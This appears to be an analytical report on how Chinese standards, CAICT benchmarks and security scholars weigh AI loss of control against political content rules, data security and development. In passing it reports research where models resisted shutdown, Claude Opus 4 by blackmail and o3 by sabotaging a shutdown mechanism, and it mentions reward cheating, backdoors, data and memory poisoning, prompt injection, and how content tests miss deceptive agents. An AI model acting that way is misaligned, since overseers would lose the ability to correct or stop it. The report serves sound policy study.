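The "core socialist values" category comes first and requires the most keywords. It opens with incitement to subvert state power, harm to national security or the country's image, and separatism. It also includes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, false and harmful information, and anything else the law prohibits. Many of these would also appear in content rules outside China.

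The minimum number of questions is slightly higher for discrimination than for core socialist values. However, the minimums cover only 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, and the company can distribute the other 870 as it likes. A company that is nervous about its filing may well use them for political topics. The full keyword library must have at least 10,000 entries, which gives the company even more discretion.

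The 90% pass mark is also less strict than it looks, because it applies to all the questions together and the standard sets no separate mark for political content in this test. If a company's bank has 2,000 questions and 400 concern core socialist values, a model could give unacceptable answers to half of those 400 and still score 90% by answering everything else perfectly. The refusal test sets a stricter limit for some of the same subjects, and officials may apply tougher tests of their own when they review a filing.

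### The missing item on loss of control

Some of the standard's provisions address technical dangers. Developers must check for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and have emergency measures for their models. The group of risks for sensitive services covers automatic control systems and critical infrastructure, but the risks it lists are false and unhelpful content. The standard includes no test for whether a model deceives its operators, copies itself or resists shutdown. The only provision on suspending service applies to users who repeatedly enter forbidden prompts.

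The advice on long-term risks in TC260's 2024 document mentioned deception, self-replication, malware, and biological and chemical weapons. But this advice was in chapter 4, and the compulsory assessment covered only chapters 5 to 8, so a company could have completed its assessment without testing for any of these dangers.

The final standard, like its first draft, leaves the advice out. This lowers the advice's status, though it probably had little effect on testing. TC260's drafters also removed several requirements unrelated to loss of control, including a check on the supply of computer chips and a ban on training with information the authorities have blocked. This suggests they were tidying the text in general, so the deletion isn't strong evidence that they had become less worried about deceptive or self-replicating AI.

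In an interview that ChinAI summarises, Zhang Linghan, a law professor and one of the standard's main drafters, explains that Chinese rules for the most advanced AI models do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The rules depend mainly on researchers behaving ethically and reporting to the government in time. For politically sensitive answers, however, companies should update a question bank every month.

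### What the industry alliance tests

The AI Safety Benchmark, which CAICT runs with the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, is another sign of which risks get routine attention. Companies don't have to pass it. The first round, in April 2024, covered content security, data security and technology ethics. Its subjects included gender bias, violence and "public order and morality", according to IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*.

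That round also included the items on hostility to humanity and on appeals for power or rights. "Power" and "rights" are both pronounced *quanli* in Chinese, but they suggest different worries. An AI that asks for rights may only be imitating science fiction, while one that seeks power is closer to the loss-of-control scenario. IAPS connects the item on power or rights with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's fear of an AI takeover, and CAICT had cited Hinton prominently in a report on its test platform. Either way, the test covered what a model wrote, which is weak evidence of what it would do with access to real systems.

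The later rounds moved to other subjects. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* reports that at the end of 2024 CAICT tested seven language models and nine multimodal models, which also process images or other media. The testers used attacks such as prompt injection, where hidden or misleading instructions make a model break its rules. In early 2025 CAICT published hallucination results for 15 models, all of which had rates above 10%. It then turned to models that write code.

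The benchmark's first round covered three kinds of harm. By 2026 it was organized by parts of the AI industry, with five categories: the AI model itself, development platforms, applications, the use of AI for security work, and infrastructure.

CAICT kept testing, but the other two Chinese safety benchmarks that Jeffrey Ding checked in 2025 had not published updates since December 2023 and January 2024. One of them, from Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University, measured how well models' values matched human values. Ding cautioned that "abandoned" was probably too harsh a word, since developers can run such tests themselves. Even so, a test that nobody repeats puts little pressure on companies that change their models every few months.

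CAICT's work on DeepSeek R1 shows how a content test can resemble research on loss of control. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group tested the 671-billion-parameter version and found that 6% of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. ChinAI reports that CAICT called this a "new type of content security risk". A filter that checks only the final answer would miss sensitive content in the reasoning steps.

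The 6% figure is hard to interpret because "sensitive" could refer to politics, violence or personal data, and a model might mention a forbidden subject only to decide that it shouldn't discuss it. The figure probably isn't comparable with the national standard's content test, but if it were, it would be within the 10% that the standard allows.

In this test, CAICT examined models' reasoning for sensitive content. Safety researchers also read models' reasoning, but mostly for signs of deception or hidden aims. CAICT has the access and staff to check Chinese models for those signs too.

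### How CAICT compares Chinese and foreign tests

In its November 2025 report, CAICT observed that Chinese and foreign benchmarks use similar methods but concentrate on different subjects. According to Concordia AI, CAICT found that foreign evaluations tend to stress frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

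CAICT's description of China's neglect of frontier risks is useful evidence because CAICT runs its own tests and has little reason to exaggerate. Other Chinese work fits the description, such as M3-SafetyBench (2025), which concentrates on content and functional safety. Yang and colleagues used its more than 170,000 items to test 19 models, and they offer the results as support for regulation and compliance checks.

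*CRiskEval* (Shi and Xiong, 2025), a Chinese-language benchmark from Tianjin University, is one exception. It covers seven types of frontier risk, measures whether a model leans towards behaviour such as acquiring resources or coordinating maliciously with others, and grades answers on a four-level scale of danger. Another exception is PACEbench, a test built by Chinese researchers to measure whether models can carry out realistic cyberattacks. Concordia AI reports that none of the seven models tested got past real defences such as web application firewalls.

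Some Chinese researchers do test for frontier risks, so the difference CAICT describes has more to do with demand than with ability. The consultancy 数世咨询 (2025) (Shushi Consulting) surveyed suppliers of security products for large models and found that compliance was the main source of demand at that stage. It expected business needs to become a second source. Suppliers that sell compliance tools have an interest in that finding, but it is consistent with the filing rules, which do not make approval depend on a CRiskEval score.

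### Data security has its own laws

China had data security laws before chatbots became popular. The Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law both date from 2021, and more detailed regulations on network data have applied since January 2025. These laws apply to organizations such as hospitals and banks whether or not they use AI, and they restrict the transfer of some data abroad.

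The academics Yi Lei and Yang Zhong (2026), in *Standard Science*, call data security risk a core issue that every country developing AI must face. They propose a standard way to assess it that covers how companies process data, manage security and handle personal information, and which technical protections they use. They don't compare data security with loss of control, so calling it "core" doesn't rank it above loss of control.

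China Unicom's *人工智能安全治理白皮书（2025）* (2025) ("White Paper on AI Safety Governance") shows what the term covers in practice. The telephone company wrote it with 11 other companies and institutions, including Huawei and Baidu. It makes data one of four classes of AI risk, next to infrastructure, models and applications. Some data risks are general, such as leaks, tampering, poor quality and breaches of the law. The others depend on the stage at which an AI system uses the data:

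- During training, attackers can poison the data by adding malicious examples. The model might then work normally until a particular phrase triggers a wrong answer.
- During fine-tuning, when a developer adapts a model to a field such as medicine or law, the extra data are often private. An attacker may be able to reconstruct some of them from the model's answers.
- When the model is in use, someone with access to the server could copy it from memory or steal what users type.
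- Many companies connect a model to a database of internal documents. Hackers can break into the database, and employees can send documents to the wrong person.

The white paper says little about data crossing borders, but it warns that networks that shift computing work between sites, sometimes in different countries, give attackers more ways in. The national standard covers data coming into China and requires companies that train on foreign data to combine it "reasonably" with domestic data. That rule may be meant to influence what a model learns rather than to prevent leaks.

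Content and data security also overlap in how China Unicom and its partners classify risks. They count training data that violate core socialist values as a data risk, and answers that violate those values as a model risk. A company that reports heavy spending on "data security" could therefore be using some of that money for political filtering.

Loss of control isn't one of the white paper's four classes of risk. The nearest passage says that AI agents' decisions may gradually drift from their original goals because of feedback from their surroundings or an attack, which would count as loss of control under the Tsinghua CISS definition. China Unicom and its partners list this drift among the risks of developing applications, alongside problems such as running AI on phones with little memory. They do advise the government to prepare laws for possible major dangers in the future.

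Commercial interests probably influenced this arrangement. Seven of the white paper's eight case studies present products or services from the contributing companies, including Huawei's protection for databases and data in use. Companies can sell encryption and access controls today, but they have much less to sell to customers worried about losing control of a model.

In one respect, the national standard is stricter about personal data than about ideology. If a company trains on personal information, assessors sample it and expect every item to have the person's consent or another legal basis. For forbidden content, up to 4% of the manually reviewed sample may fail. A company can produce a record of consent, but nobody can guarantee that a huge collection of text contains no objectionable sentence, so the difference doesn't mean regulators care more about privacy than about subversion.

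CAICT wrote in its January 2026 report that AI risks take more varied forms than traditional network and data risks, that defences against them are still experimental, and that testing is more difficult. Data security, by contrast, has established laws, products and inspectors, which helps explain why it takes up so much of the advice to companies.

### Is political control the main driver?

Some Western analysts think political control comes first. The China Media Project argues that the standard protects ordinary users but gives priority to the regime's security. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University concluded from four Chinese documents that risk management was a first priority, especially where undesirable content or national security risks threatened the regime (Arcesati and Creemers, *Chinese Assessments of AI*, 2024).

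The order of the 31 risks supports this view, and so does the way some people involved interpret them. China Media Project found sample questions that one of the main drafting bodies helped write. In these questions, advocating human rights can count as a threat to state power, and academic research or public art can count as terrorism or extremism. If companies follow such examples, even the risks that look familiar from other countries have a political use. The questions were, however, a commercial supplement and not part of the standard.

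China Media Project also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's cultural work instead. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some programmes, along with official initiatives. The DeepSeek answer came through an outside provider, which suggests that the bias was in the model and not in a filter on DeepSeek's website. Three models are a small sample, but their answers are what we would expect if the content rules worked.

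One reply is that the rules cover much more than politics. Of the 31 risks, 23 are outside the group on core socialist values, and they account for 730 of the 1,130 questions in the table. Companies must let parents limit children's time on a service, and must not sell minors things they are too young to buy. They must also give users an easy way to keep their conversations out of training data. Fraud isn't listed separately, but some of it would fall under false and harmful information.

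The range of risks listed shows that the rules have several purposes, though counting the risks can mislead. The drafters divided discrimination into nine types but put subverting state power and overthrowing the socialist system in a single entry. They could have merged the discrimination types or split the single entry without changing what companies had to do. The rules also list core socialist values first and give them a larger keyword quota. This is better evidence of the drafters' priorities, because they had no technical reason to put that group first. Political control is probably the leading motive for the content rules, but it isn't the only one, and it doesn't explain China's data laws in the same way.

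Another reply is that the system for enforcing these rules could later serve other purposes. Companies are already used to filing, regulators have staff who know how to test models, and developers must reassess a model after an important update. Regulators also keep a separate algorithm registry, which listed 3,739 generative AI tools when ChinAI described it in 2025. Few governments know in such detail which AI services are available to their citizens. The 2024 document and CAICT's first benchmark show that the people who run this system have thought about deception and hostility to humans.

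However, adding loss of control to the existing test would achieve little. If TC260 made it the 32nd risk and gave it 50 questions in a bank of 2,000, a model that failed all 50 and answered everything else acceptably would score 97.5%, well above the pass mark. The new risk would need its own limit, as the refusal tests have.

The test's question-and-answer format also makes it poorly suited to measuring loss of control. Testers can find out whether a model insults a minority or gives away a phone number by asking it questions, because the harm is in the answer. Loss of control depends on what a system does over many steps when it has tools and some freedom to act. A model could give a reassuring answer about shutdown and still interfere with it during a task. To test for this, testers would have to watch agents work in realistic computer environments, which is slower and more expensive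 than marking 1,000 answers.

The rules also apply too late and to too few systems. The standard covers services for the public, mainly those that can influence public opinion. A developer could use a powerful model internally for months, and that model could cause a loss of control before the developer had to file anything. To address this, regulators would need powers over internal use as well as a new set of tests.

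## Where do Chinese national security scholars place loss of control?

Chinese scholars of security and international relations mostly write about how terrorists, hackers and foreign governments, especially the American one, might use AI. Most of their work mentions loss of control briefly or not at all. The clearest exception is Li Yan, a researcher at a leading national security think tank, who named it as one of two global dangers in autumn 2025. Tsinghua CISS gave it more attention during 2026, though still less than cyberattacks and biological weapons.

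These scholars write for different readers than CAICT does. CISS takes research commissions from the foreign ministry, among others, and holds regular unofficial talks with American and European experts. Dangers that cross borders give the two sides a reason to talk, unlike flaws that a Chinese regulator could fix alone.

### Six essays on misuse

In March 2026 CISS published *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* ("The Misuse of AI by Non-State Actors and Its Impact on International Security"). Its six essays followed talks in Munich with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation group.

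| Author | Main harms | Likelihood | Closest passage to loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu Chuanying | Weapons proliferation, bioterrorism, cyberattacks, disinformation | No estimate, but misuse is cheap and rewarding | AI's growing ability to evolve by itself makes misuse easier |
| Xiao Qian | Cyberattacks, disinformation, weapons of mass destruction, autonomous systems | Cyberattacks and disinformation are near-term risks; weapons are less likely but extremely severe | "Meaningful human control" is a red line |
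| Sun Chenghao | Terrorist propaganda, recruitment and planning | Already happening, but scattered and experimental | None |
| Li Qiang | Separatism, election interference, terrorism, hatred, privacy violations | Real, not imaginary | AI agents that cheat on their rewards |
| Qi Haotian | Cyberattacks, disinformation, biological risks, autonomous systems | Highest where AI capability meets weak oversight | None |
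| Zheng Lefeng | Biological, cyber and nuclear threats, terrorism with AI weapons | No estimate, but non-state actors are the hardest factor to guard against | Human control of nuclear weapons |

None of the six treats loss of control as a risk of its own. CISS had set misuse as the topic, so this omission is weaker evidence than it would be in a general survey of AI risks. How the six handle problems that lie between misuse and loss of control is more revealing.

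Li Qiang, who wrote the CISS glossary entry that defines loss of control, lists ways non-state actors could abuse AI agents. One is cheating on rewards, which normally means that an AI system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Safety researchers usually call this misalignment, and it can happen without an attacker. Li Qiang lists it alongside poisoning an agent's memory, which does require an attacker. The essay also defines non-state actors broadly enough to include companies and universities, so a laboratory that carelessly trained a dangerous system would qualify. But Li Qiang doesn't discuss this possibility, and the essay mainly describes companies as helping the regulator.

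Sun describes another case that fits awkwardly under misuse. In 2021 a young British man tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after weeks of conversation with a chatbot he had set up as a virtual girlfriend, which had encouraged his sense of grievance and his violent fantasies. Sun uses the case to warn that terrorists could build chatbots to recruit people, but no terrorist group ran this one, and its developer presumably didn't want it to encourage an assassination. Sun's other evidence is more conventional and includes a video with an AI-generated newsreader that supporters of Islamic State's Khorasan branch circulated after the 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall.

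Xiao Qian comes closest to ranking risks by likelihood, and presents the order in the table as an emerging international consensus. Leading scientists expressed a similar worry about cyberattacks in a statement signed in London in April 2026, which warned that unskilled groups might acquire some state-level methods within a year. Yet Xiao gives more space to biological and chemical weapons than to cyberattacks. The main evidence is a RAND study in which three AI models from 2024 gave researchers fairly accurate guidance on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA.

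CAICT gave loss of control a medium-low priority partly because it seemed unlikely in the near term. Xiao also considers an attack with such weapons unlikely, but doesn't give it a lower priority for that reason. One explanation may be that Xiao could cite experiments on existing models. Another is that governments already have treaties, police and intelligence services to deal with people who want to build weapons, but no established institution deals with an AI system that has escaped its operators.

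Xiao recommends limiting the release of models with proven abilities in weapons-related fields or in advanced deception. If Xiao means models that deceive their own operators, limiting them would also help prevent loss of control. But the essay is about misuse, so Xiao could equally mean models that help people commit fraud.

Qi makes the strongest claim about where the danger lies. He argues that the most serious AI risks often arise where networks of people operate under fragmented regulation, and that superior technical capability matters less. For example, he thinks AI tools for biological design become highly dangerous only when laboratories are poorly supervised, materials can cross borders and practical know-how spreads online. His claim is plausible for bioterrorism, because a terrorist needs all three conditions. It is less convincing for loss of control, because a model that could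 deceive its operators would be a problem even in a well-regulated laboratory.

Other work on biological risk has the same focus. According to Concordia AI, Xiao Xi, dean of the School of International and Public Affairs at Jilin University, warns that AI can make it easier to obtain and reconstruct dangerous biological materials. She is especially worried about models whose safeguards have been removed. She points out that there is no specialised binding treaty on AI, and that the Biological Weapons Convention has no legally binding way to check compliance. She also expects AI to improve early warning of outbreaks. The danger she describes comes from bioterrorists, and better-behaved models would reduce it only as long as nobody could remove their safeguards.

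### Does the comparison with nuclear weapons mislead?

Some security scholars think talk of catastrophe has itself become a problem. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argue this in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the Nuclear Analogy Trap"), an article in Peking University's *Journal of International Studies*. They object to proposals that treat AI like nuclear technology, such as computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's call to restrict the spread of the most advanced AI and UN Secretary-General António Guterres's 2023 call for an AI body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

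They call the first mistake the "disruptive technology" error, which is to liken AI to nuclear technology because each stood out from the other technologies of its time. Nuclear technology came out of secret laboratories and has a limited range of uses, while AI depends heavily on open research and people keep finding new uses for it.

The risks differ too. With nuclear technology, regulators know the danger but may not know who has the material, which Su and Jia call "information asymmetry". With AI, they see "shared ignorance", because neither regulators nor developers can predict what the dangers will be or where they will appear. Su and Jia fear that the nuclear comparison will turn AI into a matter of national security, discourage open-source work and draw money away from whatever technology becomes important next.

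The second mistake Su and Jia identify is the "Cold War" error. The United States and the Soviet Union traded little and competed for global dominance, while China and the United States depend on each other economically and other countries have more influence now. Governments could restrict nuclear weapons by guarding scarce uranium and plutonium, but AI is made from algorithms, data and computing power, which spread more easily. Their example of a policy based on this error is the American export framework of January 2025, which restricted advanced chips and AI model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). They argue that DeepSeek's open release of its models shows why such a blockade can't work. They also accuse American hawks of promoting Cold War comparisons to win support at home for a harder line on China.

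Su and Jia conclude that experts have frightened the public more than any real disaster has. They want experts to try calmer comparisons for AI, such as electricity or the steam engine. They come closest to discussing loss of control when they urge experts to separate short-term from long-term risks, so that talk of superintelligence and doomsday doesn't distract from more immediate problems.

The article is persuasive about methods. Inspectors can't count copies of a model as they count fuel rods, although the large stocks of advanced chips needed to train the best models are easier to monitor than Su and Jia suggest. But the flaws in the nuclear analogy don't make a catastrophe unlikely, because someone can worry about losing control of AI based on how models behave in tests, without thinking about nuclear weapons at all. And if nobody can foresee the dangers, nobody has grounds to tell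 the public that its fears are exaggerated.

Some of their colleagues still draw on the nuclear comparison. Zheng agrees that governments can't simply copy the rules against nuclear proliferation, but wants non-proliferation rules for the most dangerous uses of AI. In a later CISS collection, Qi and Dong Ting both take the hotline between Washington and Moscow as a model.

### Rivals, spies and political stability

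Many of these scholars see American policy as the most pressing AI threat to China's national security. Li Yan argued in a 2025 newspaper commentary, *三个角度看清美对华科技竞争"牌局"* ("Three Ways to Read the US Technology Contest with China"), that the American effort to hold back Chinese technology would be hard to reverse under any president. The introduction to *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Guancha's interview with Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, describes almost a decade of rising pressure, beginning with restrictions on Huawei.

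Cai takes a milder view in an academic article, *超越"修昔底德陷阱"?* ("Beyond the Thucydides Trap?"), whose title refers to the idea that a rising power and an established one tend to go to war. She argues that linked supply chains and shared risks make outright confrontation less likely, and that the dangers of AI give the two countries a reason to cooperate.

Military AI is another major concern. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* ("The Impact of US Military AI on China-US Strategic Stability"), warn that American use of AI in weapons could encourage a pre-emptive nuclear strike or set off an arms race. They recommend global rules, but also a major effort to improve China's ability to fight with AI. If both countries made such an effort, each would have more autonomous military systems to keep under control.

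These authors also treat political stability as a national security matter. In an essay on misuse, Li Qiang lists separatism and interference in elections and government decisions as national security risks. Li Yan accuses the United States of using ideologically slanted AI models for "cognitive warfare", meaning attempts to shape what people in other countries think. Officials make a similar judgement in TC260's September 2025 guidelines for AI emergencies, as described in Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. The example for the highest of the four severity levels is large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data is one level lower. The guidelines don't mention loss of control.

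The government's arms control white paper of November 2025 covers many of the same threats. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, notes in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* that the white papers of 1995 and 2005 had no comparable chapter on emerging fields such as AI and cyberspace. In the English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the government complains of foreign espionage and cyberattacks. It also says no country should use information technology to spread disinformation or instigate "color revolutions", the government's term for uprisings it believes foreign powers encourage.

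AI receives less attention as a cause of catastrophe. The government says that security concerns about AI and dual-use chemicals (those with both civilian and military uses) are "becoming increasingly prominent". It gives this point only part of a sentence and briefly mentions a workshop on the subject, while the same section has several paragraphs on the chemical weapons that Japan abandoned in China after the Second World War. The section on biosecurity warns about the misuse of new biotechnologies without mentioning AI.

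Concordia AI found no mention of AI-driven risks in the nuclear and cyber sections either, and suggests that the government may have singled out chemicals simply to draw attention to its workshop with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. China's 2025 statement to that organisation, *中国代表团在禁化武组织第110届执理会议题9"新兴技术"下所作发言*, fits this reading. Much of it promotes AI training for developing countries, including a course in Shanghai for 39 people from 28 countries.

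The white paper also calls for people to keep control of weapon systems and for countries to avoid an AI arms race. China had made similar demands in its 2025 submission to the UN on military AI, *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, which adds that no country should use AI to seek absolute military advantage. These are rules for governments that might choose to let a machine decide when to fire. Loss of control in the narrow sense is a different problem, in which a government wants to stay in control but can't. Concordia AI's summary of the white paper does not cover this problem.

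### Where loss of control counts as a danger in its own right

Li Yan heads research on technology and cybersecurity at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading national security think tank. In an interview about technological competition with the United States, Li Yan said that AI and other cyberspace technologies would bring unprecedented uncertainty. AI Safety in China reports the two global risks she named:

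- People could lose control over advanced AI systems that learn by themselves. Li Yan noted that Guterres had compared this danger to pandemics.
- Great powers could misjudge each other's strategic intentions, with uncertainty about technology making such mistakes more likely. Without effective crisis management, this could spiral into an uncontrollable confrontation.

The first risk is loss of control in the narrow sense, which could happen without a terrorist or a hostile state. Li Yan ranks it equally with conflict between great powers, which is high for a security scholar. However, much of the interview criticises American policy, and the newsletter reports no specific measure against loss of control. The interview shows that a senior expert at an important institution takes the risk seriously, but not that the institution is working on it.

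CISS gave loss of control more attention in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), a collection it published in June, after the Chinese and American presidents had agreed to start government talks on AI. Xiao Qian's essay puts "loss-of-control risk" first among the subjects that experts from the two countries have discussed. But the two risks Xiao singles out for particular attention are again cyberattacks and biological weapons. Sun begins a list of technical risks with AI agents that get out of control, ahead of models that nobody can explain and models that state falsehoods. Neither author says the order reflects importance.

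The other essays use the language of control for different subjects. Qi uses *shikong* for a runaway arms race and for battles that move too fast for commanders. Lu compares the American and Chinese routes to AGI and calls China's more stable and controllable, but doesn't discuss whether people could control an AGI once they had built it.

By September, Xiao was arguing in *Foreign Policy* that incidents involving the most advanced AI systems were increasing and that China and the United States had begun to agree on the importance of AI safety. As evidence, Xiao said that the heads of leading laboratories in both countries, including DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, were talking openly about AGI. This is a noticeable change of emphasis from the March essay on terrorists and criminals. The occasion may explain it as much as any change of mind, since Xiao was now making the case to American readers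 for government talks.

The June collection does offer one strong reason to treat loss of control as a national security problem. Xiao argues that as AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand, governments will struggle to tell a technical failure from a deliberate attack. If a Chinese company's AI agent broke into an American port's computers while pursuing a harmless goal, the damage might be small, but the US government would have to decide quickly whether the Chinese government had ordered the break-in. One of Li Yan's two dangers, loss of control, could then lead to the other, strategic misjudgement.

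Qi proposes a communication channel that officials in the two countries would use to find out whether a dangerous AI anomaly was real, whether someone had disguised it and whether it was still spreading. Each side would send a short standard message giving the time of the incident, the sectors affected, how confident it was about the source and what it had done to contain the problem. The channel is deliberately narrow and wouldn't be used to assign blame or resolve the crisis. Qi designed it for military emergencies, but it would be just as useful if an AI system had escaped its operators and neither government knew whether anyone was directing it.

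## How do the AI divide and the need for development compete with loss of control?

Many Chinese authors treat falling behind in AI as a danger in itself. For China, the danger is dependence on foreign technology, and for poorer countries it is exclusion from AI's benefits. The gap between those that have AI capability and those that lack it is called the AI divide (智能鸿沟). On this view, a safety measure that slows development reduces one risk but increases the risk of falling behind.

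Two recent overviews give very different amounts of attention to the AI divide and loss of control. Nearly half the pages of Fudan's July 2026 report on global AI governance cover the divide and cooperation with poorer countries, while about four pages cover loss of control. The November 2025 annual overview from Tsinghua's I-AIIG discusses loss of control several times and barely mentions the divide. Narrowing the divide and preventing loss of control conflict less than this difference suggests. They conflict mainly over whether companies should release their most capable models for anyone to download.

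### Falling behind as a security risk

An essay on Tsinghua CISS's website argues that great powers must always stay among the leaders in technology. It also argues that safety and governance are indispensable in AI and will help decide who wins, so it treats safety partly as a way to compete.

In the Fudan report, *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, Yao Xu and colleagues (2026) say they believe the United States now wants to build an "absolute capability gap" rather than just stay ahead. Their evidence includes a 2025 executive order on American leadership in AI and the Genesis Mission, a national programme for using AI in scientific research. They count export controls on advanced chips among the tools America uses to hold China back. Yet they cite Stanford's AI Index, which found that the best American models were only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese ones in March 2026.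 On this account, China's problem is that Washington could cut off the chips it needs to improve its models, more than that the models are poor.

For poorer countries, Yao and colleagues divide the problem into six gaps:

- **Computing:** North America, Europe and Asia have 484 of the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers. This is weak evidence of a gap between rich and poor, since Asia includes both.
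- **Data:** In 2023, 93% of people in high-income countries used the internet, compared with 27% in low-income ones. Most training data are in English.
- **Algorithms:** American institutions released 40 notable models in 2024, Chinese ones 15 and European ones three.
- **Tokens:** Companies charge for AI by the token, a small unit of text. Models often split words in languages such as Thai, Swahili and Amharic into many more tokens than English words. If a request in Swahili takes three times as many tokens, it costs three times as much.
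- **Applications:** Weak industries and a shortage of skilled workers make AI harder to use.
- **Ecosystem:** About 2.2 billion people have no internet access, many countries lack reliable electricity, and about a third of Africa's computer science graduates leave for richer countries.

Yao and colleagues fear that these countries will supply raw data, then pay foreign companies for products made from it. They also see a security problem, because governments with few experts struggle to detect deepfakes, stop cyberattacks or respond to data leaks.

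### What balancing means for a safety measure

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for giving development and security equal weight. It also says all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI.

Some scholars who apply the formula put development first. In an article on China's approach to global AI security, Liu Shiqiang and Xu Huiyuan (2025) list four things China is doing, beginning with speeding up its own AI development. Zhang Dongdong (2024) discusses a "development deficit" before a security deficit, though this order may just follow that of three Chinese diplomatic initiatives, on development, security and civilisation. He also rejects what he calls the Western pursuit of "absolute security". Officials responsible for security also stress growth. Li (2025) reported in *Governance, tech key to healthy AI* that the chief engineer of China's internet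 regulator said the country would keep prioritising AI development from 2026 to 2030.

In practice, the formula means that a safety measure must justify any harm it does to growth. Suppose a regulator wants every advanced model to spend three months in tests for deception and resistance to shutdown. Officials would have to weigh the danger the tests would prevent against the losses the delay would cause Chinese companies. If they also see falling behind the United States as a security threat, the delay counts against the tests as both lost growth and lost security. American officials can reason the same way. Yao and colleagues quote the US government's 2025 action plan, which says that America and its allies "must win this race".

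In March 2024, Xue Lan, the head of I-AIIG, said that preventing AI risks costs far more than the harm they might cause, according to the China Development Research Foundation's summary. Xue may have meant that defence costs more than attack, since the same sentence begins by saying that misusing AI is cheap. Taken literally, the statement would be an argument against most safety spending, which would be odd from someone who has warned of extreme risks.

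Yao and colleagues apply the formula to loss of control. Nobody agrees on how to recognise AGI, so regulators can make two mistakes. If AGI arrives sooner than they expect, they miss the chance to intervene and the risk of losing control rises sharply. If they tighten the rules because they wrongly think AGI has arrived, they hold back innovation and society loses the economic benefits.

Yao and colleagues present these mistakes as a dilemma and don't say which is worse. But a rule that proves too strict is easier to correct, because a government can repeal it, while people might never regain control of an AGI. Yao and colleagues could reply that a lost technological position is also hard to recover, since they argue that countries find it expensive to leave a foreign system once they have built on it. Even so, that loss would be better than a permanent loss of control, because countries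 could still recover from it.

Elsewhere, Yao and colleagues suggest that governments limit the trade-off by setting firm red lines where human survival or strategic stability is at stake, and regulating flexibly where the risks are lower. Under this rule, officials shouldn't accept more risk of losing control in return for faster growth. It is hard to decide when a commercial AI agent has become autonomous enough for the stricter rules, and Yao and colleagues offer no threshold.

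Some Chinese experts reject the equal weighting. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development: Better slow than sorry* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences discussed why safety should be the top priority.

### How much room Fudan gives to loss of control

The table uses the contents page and headings of the Chinese edition of Fudan's report. Each part, section and page counts once, under its main subject. "Loss of control" includes the passages on AI consciousness and deception.

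| Unit | Total | AI divide and North–South cooperation | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Sections | 13 | 5 | 1 |
| Subsections | 32 | 10 | 2 |
| Numbered pages | 49 | 22 | 4 |
| Numbered main conclusions | 5 | 3 | 0 |

Seven of the 22 pages in the third column describe China's own projects abroad, which get more space than loss of control. The other two main conclusions are about the balance between development and security and about competition between great powers. Fudan has a separate report on superintelligence, so these counts don't measure the university's overall interest in the subject.

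The order of topics gives a different impression, because loss of control comes first in the part on security risks, ahead of military AI, biological weapons, unemployment and deepfakes. The opening example is Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that found more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities in its first month of closed testing. Such a model could do great damage in the wrong hands, but finding vulnerabilities was its assigned task, so the example doesn't show loss of control in the narrow sense.

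In the following pages, Yao and colleagues describe something closer to loss of control in the narrow sense: a possible future AI that people could neither understand nor stop from improving itself. They also warn that current training may teach a model to follow rules only on the surface. As evidence, they cite tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, facing shutdown, used blackmail in 84% of scenarios, and OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79% of runs.

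The English edition says that nobody had told o3 to sabotage the shutdown mechanism in these tests, while the Chinese edition appears to say that nobody had told the models to cooperate with being shut down. Readers need the Chinese edition's detail to interpret the 79%, because resisting shutdown is more worrying when a model has been explicitly told to accept it.

The English edition also omits two references to *shikong* (loss of control). The Chinese list of intolerable risks begins with the "systemic loss of control" of highly autonomous systems, but the English list has "systemic failures" instead. The Chinese text also describes Western governments turning away from preventing loss of control, while the English refers only to "risk prevention". Loss of control is therefore less prominent in Fudan's translation than in the original.

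### What Fudan wants governments to do

Yao and colleagues think competition between great powers makes all these risks harder to manage. Incompatible rules raise costs and let companies train or run AI wherever the law is weakest, which could start a race to the bottom. Smaller countries face pressure to choose a side and may then become tied to its technology.

They consider a single strict global system unrealistic, so they recommend starting with limits that countries can accept now, such as limits on disinformation, cyberattacks and the misuse of models. Loss of control isn't among their examples, even though it is first on the Chinese list of intolerable risks. The omission may reflect what they think governments can agree on, but it would leave the gravest risk for later.

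For cooperation between richer and poorer countries, Yao and colleagues name four priorities:

1. Build shared computing centres, or have advanced countries supply computing power and open models.
2. Train specialists and regulators, help draft laws and support new companies.
3. Use AI for local needs such as farming and health care, with fairer rules on data.
4. Help poorer countries assess AI safety and share warnings about threats.

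The fourth would be the most useful against loss of control, but the examples are tools for making local government algorithms more transparent and for detecting false information during elections. Neither would show whether a model deceives its operators.

Their advice to China follows the same pattern. One of their three proposed "pathways" gives equal weight to safety and development and includes work on autonomous weapons and shared threat information. They end it by urging China to place development "at the center of AI governance" and to stop security and politics from dominating the subject.

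### I-AIIG worries about a different gap

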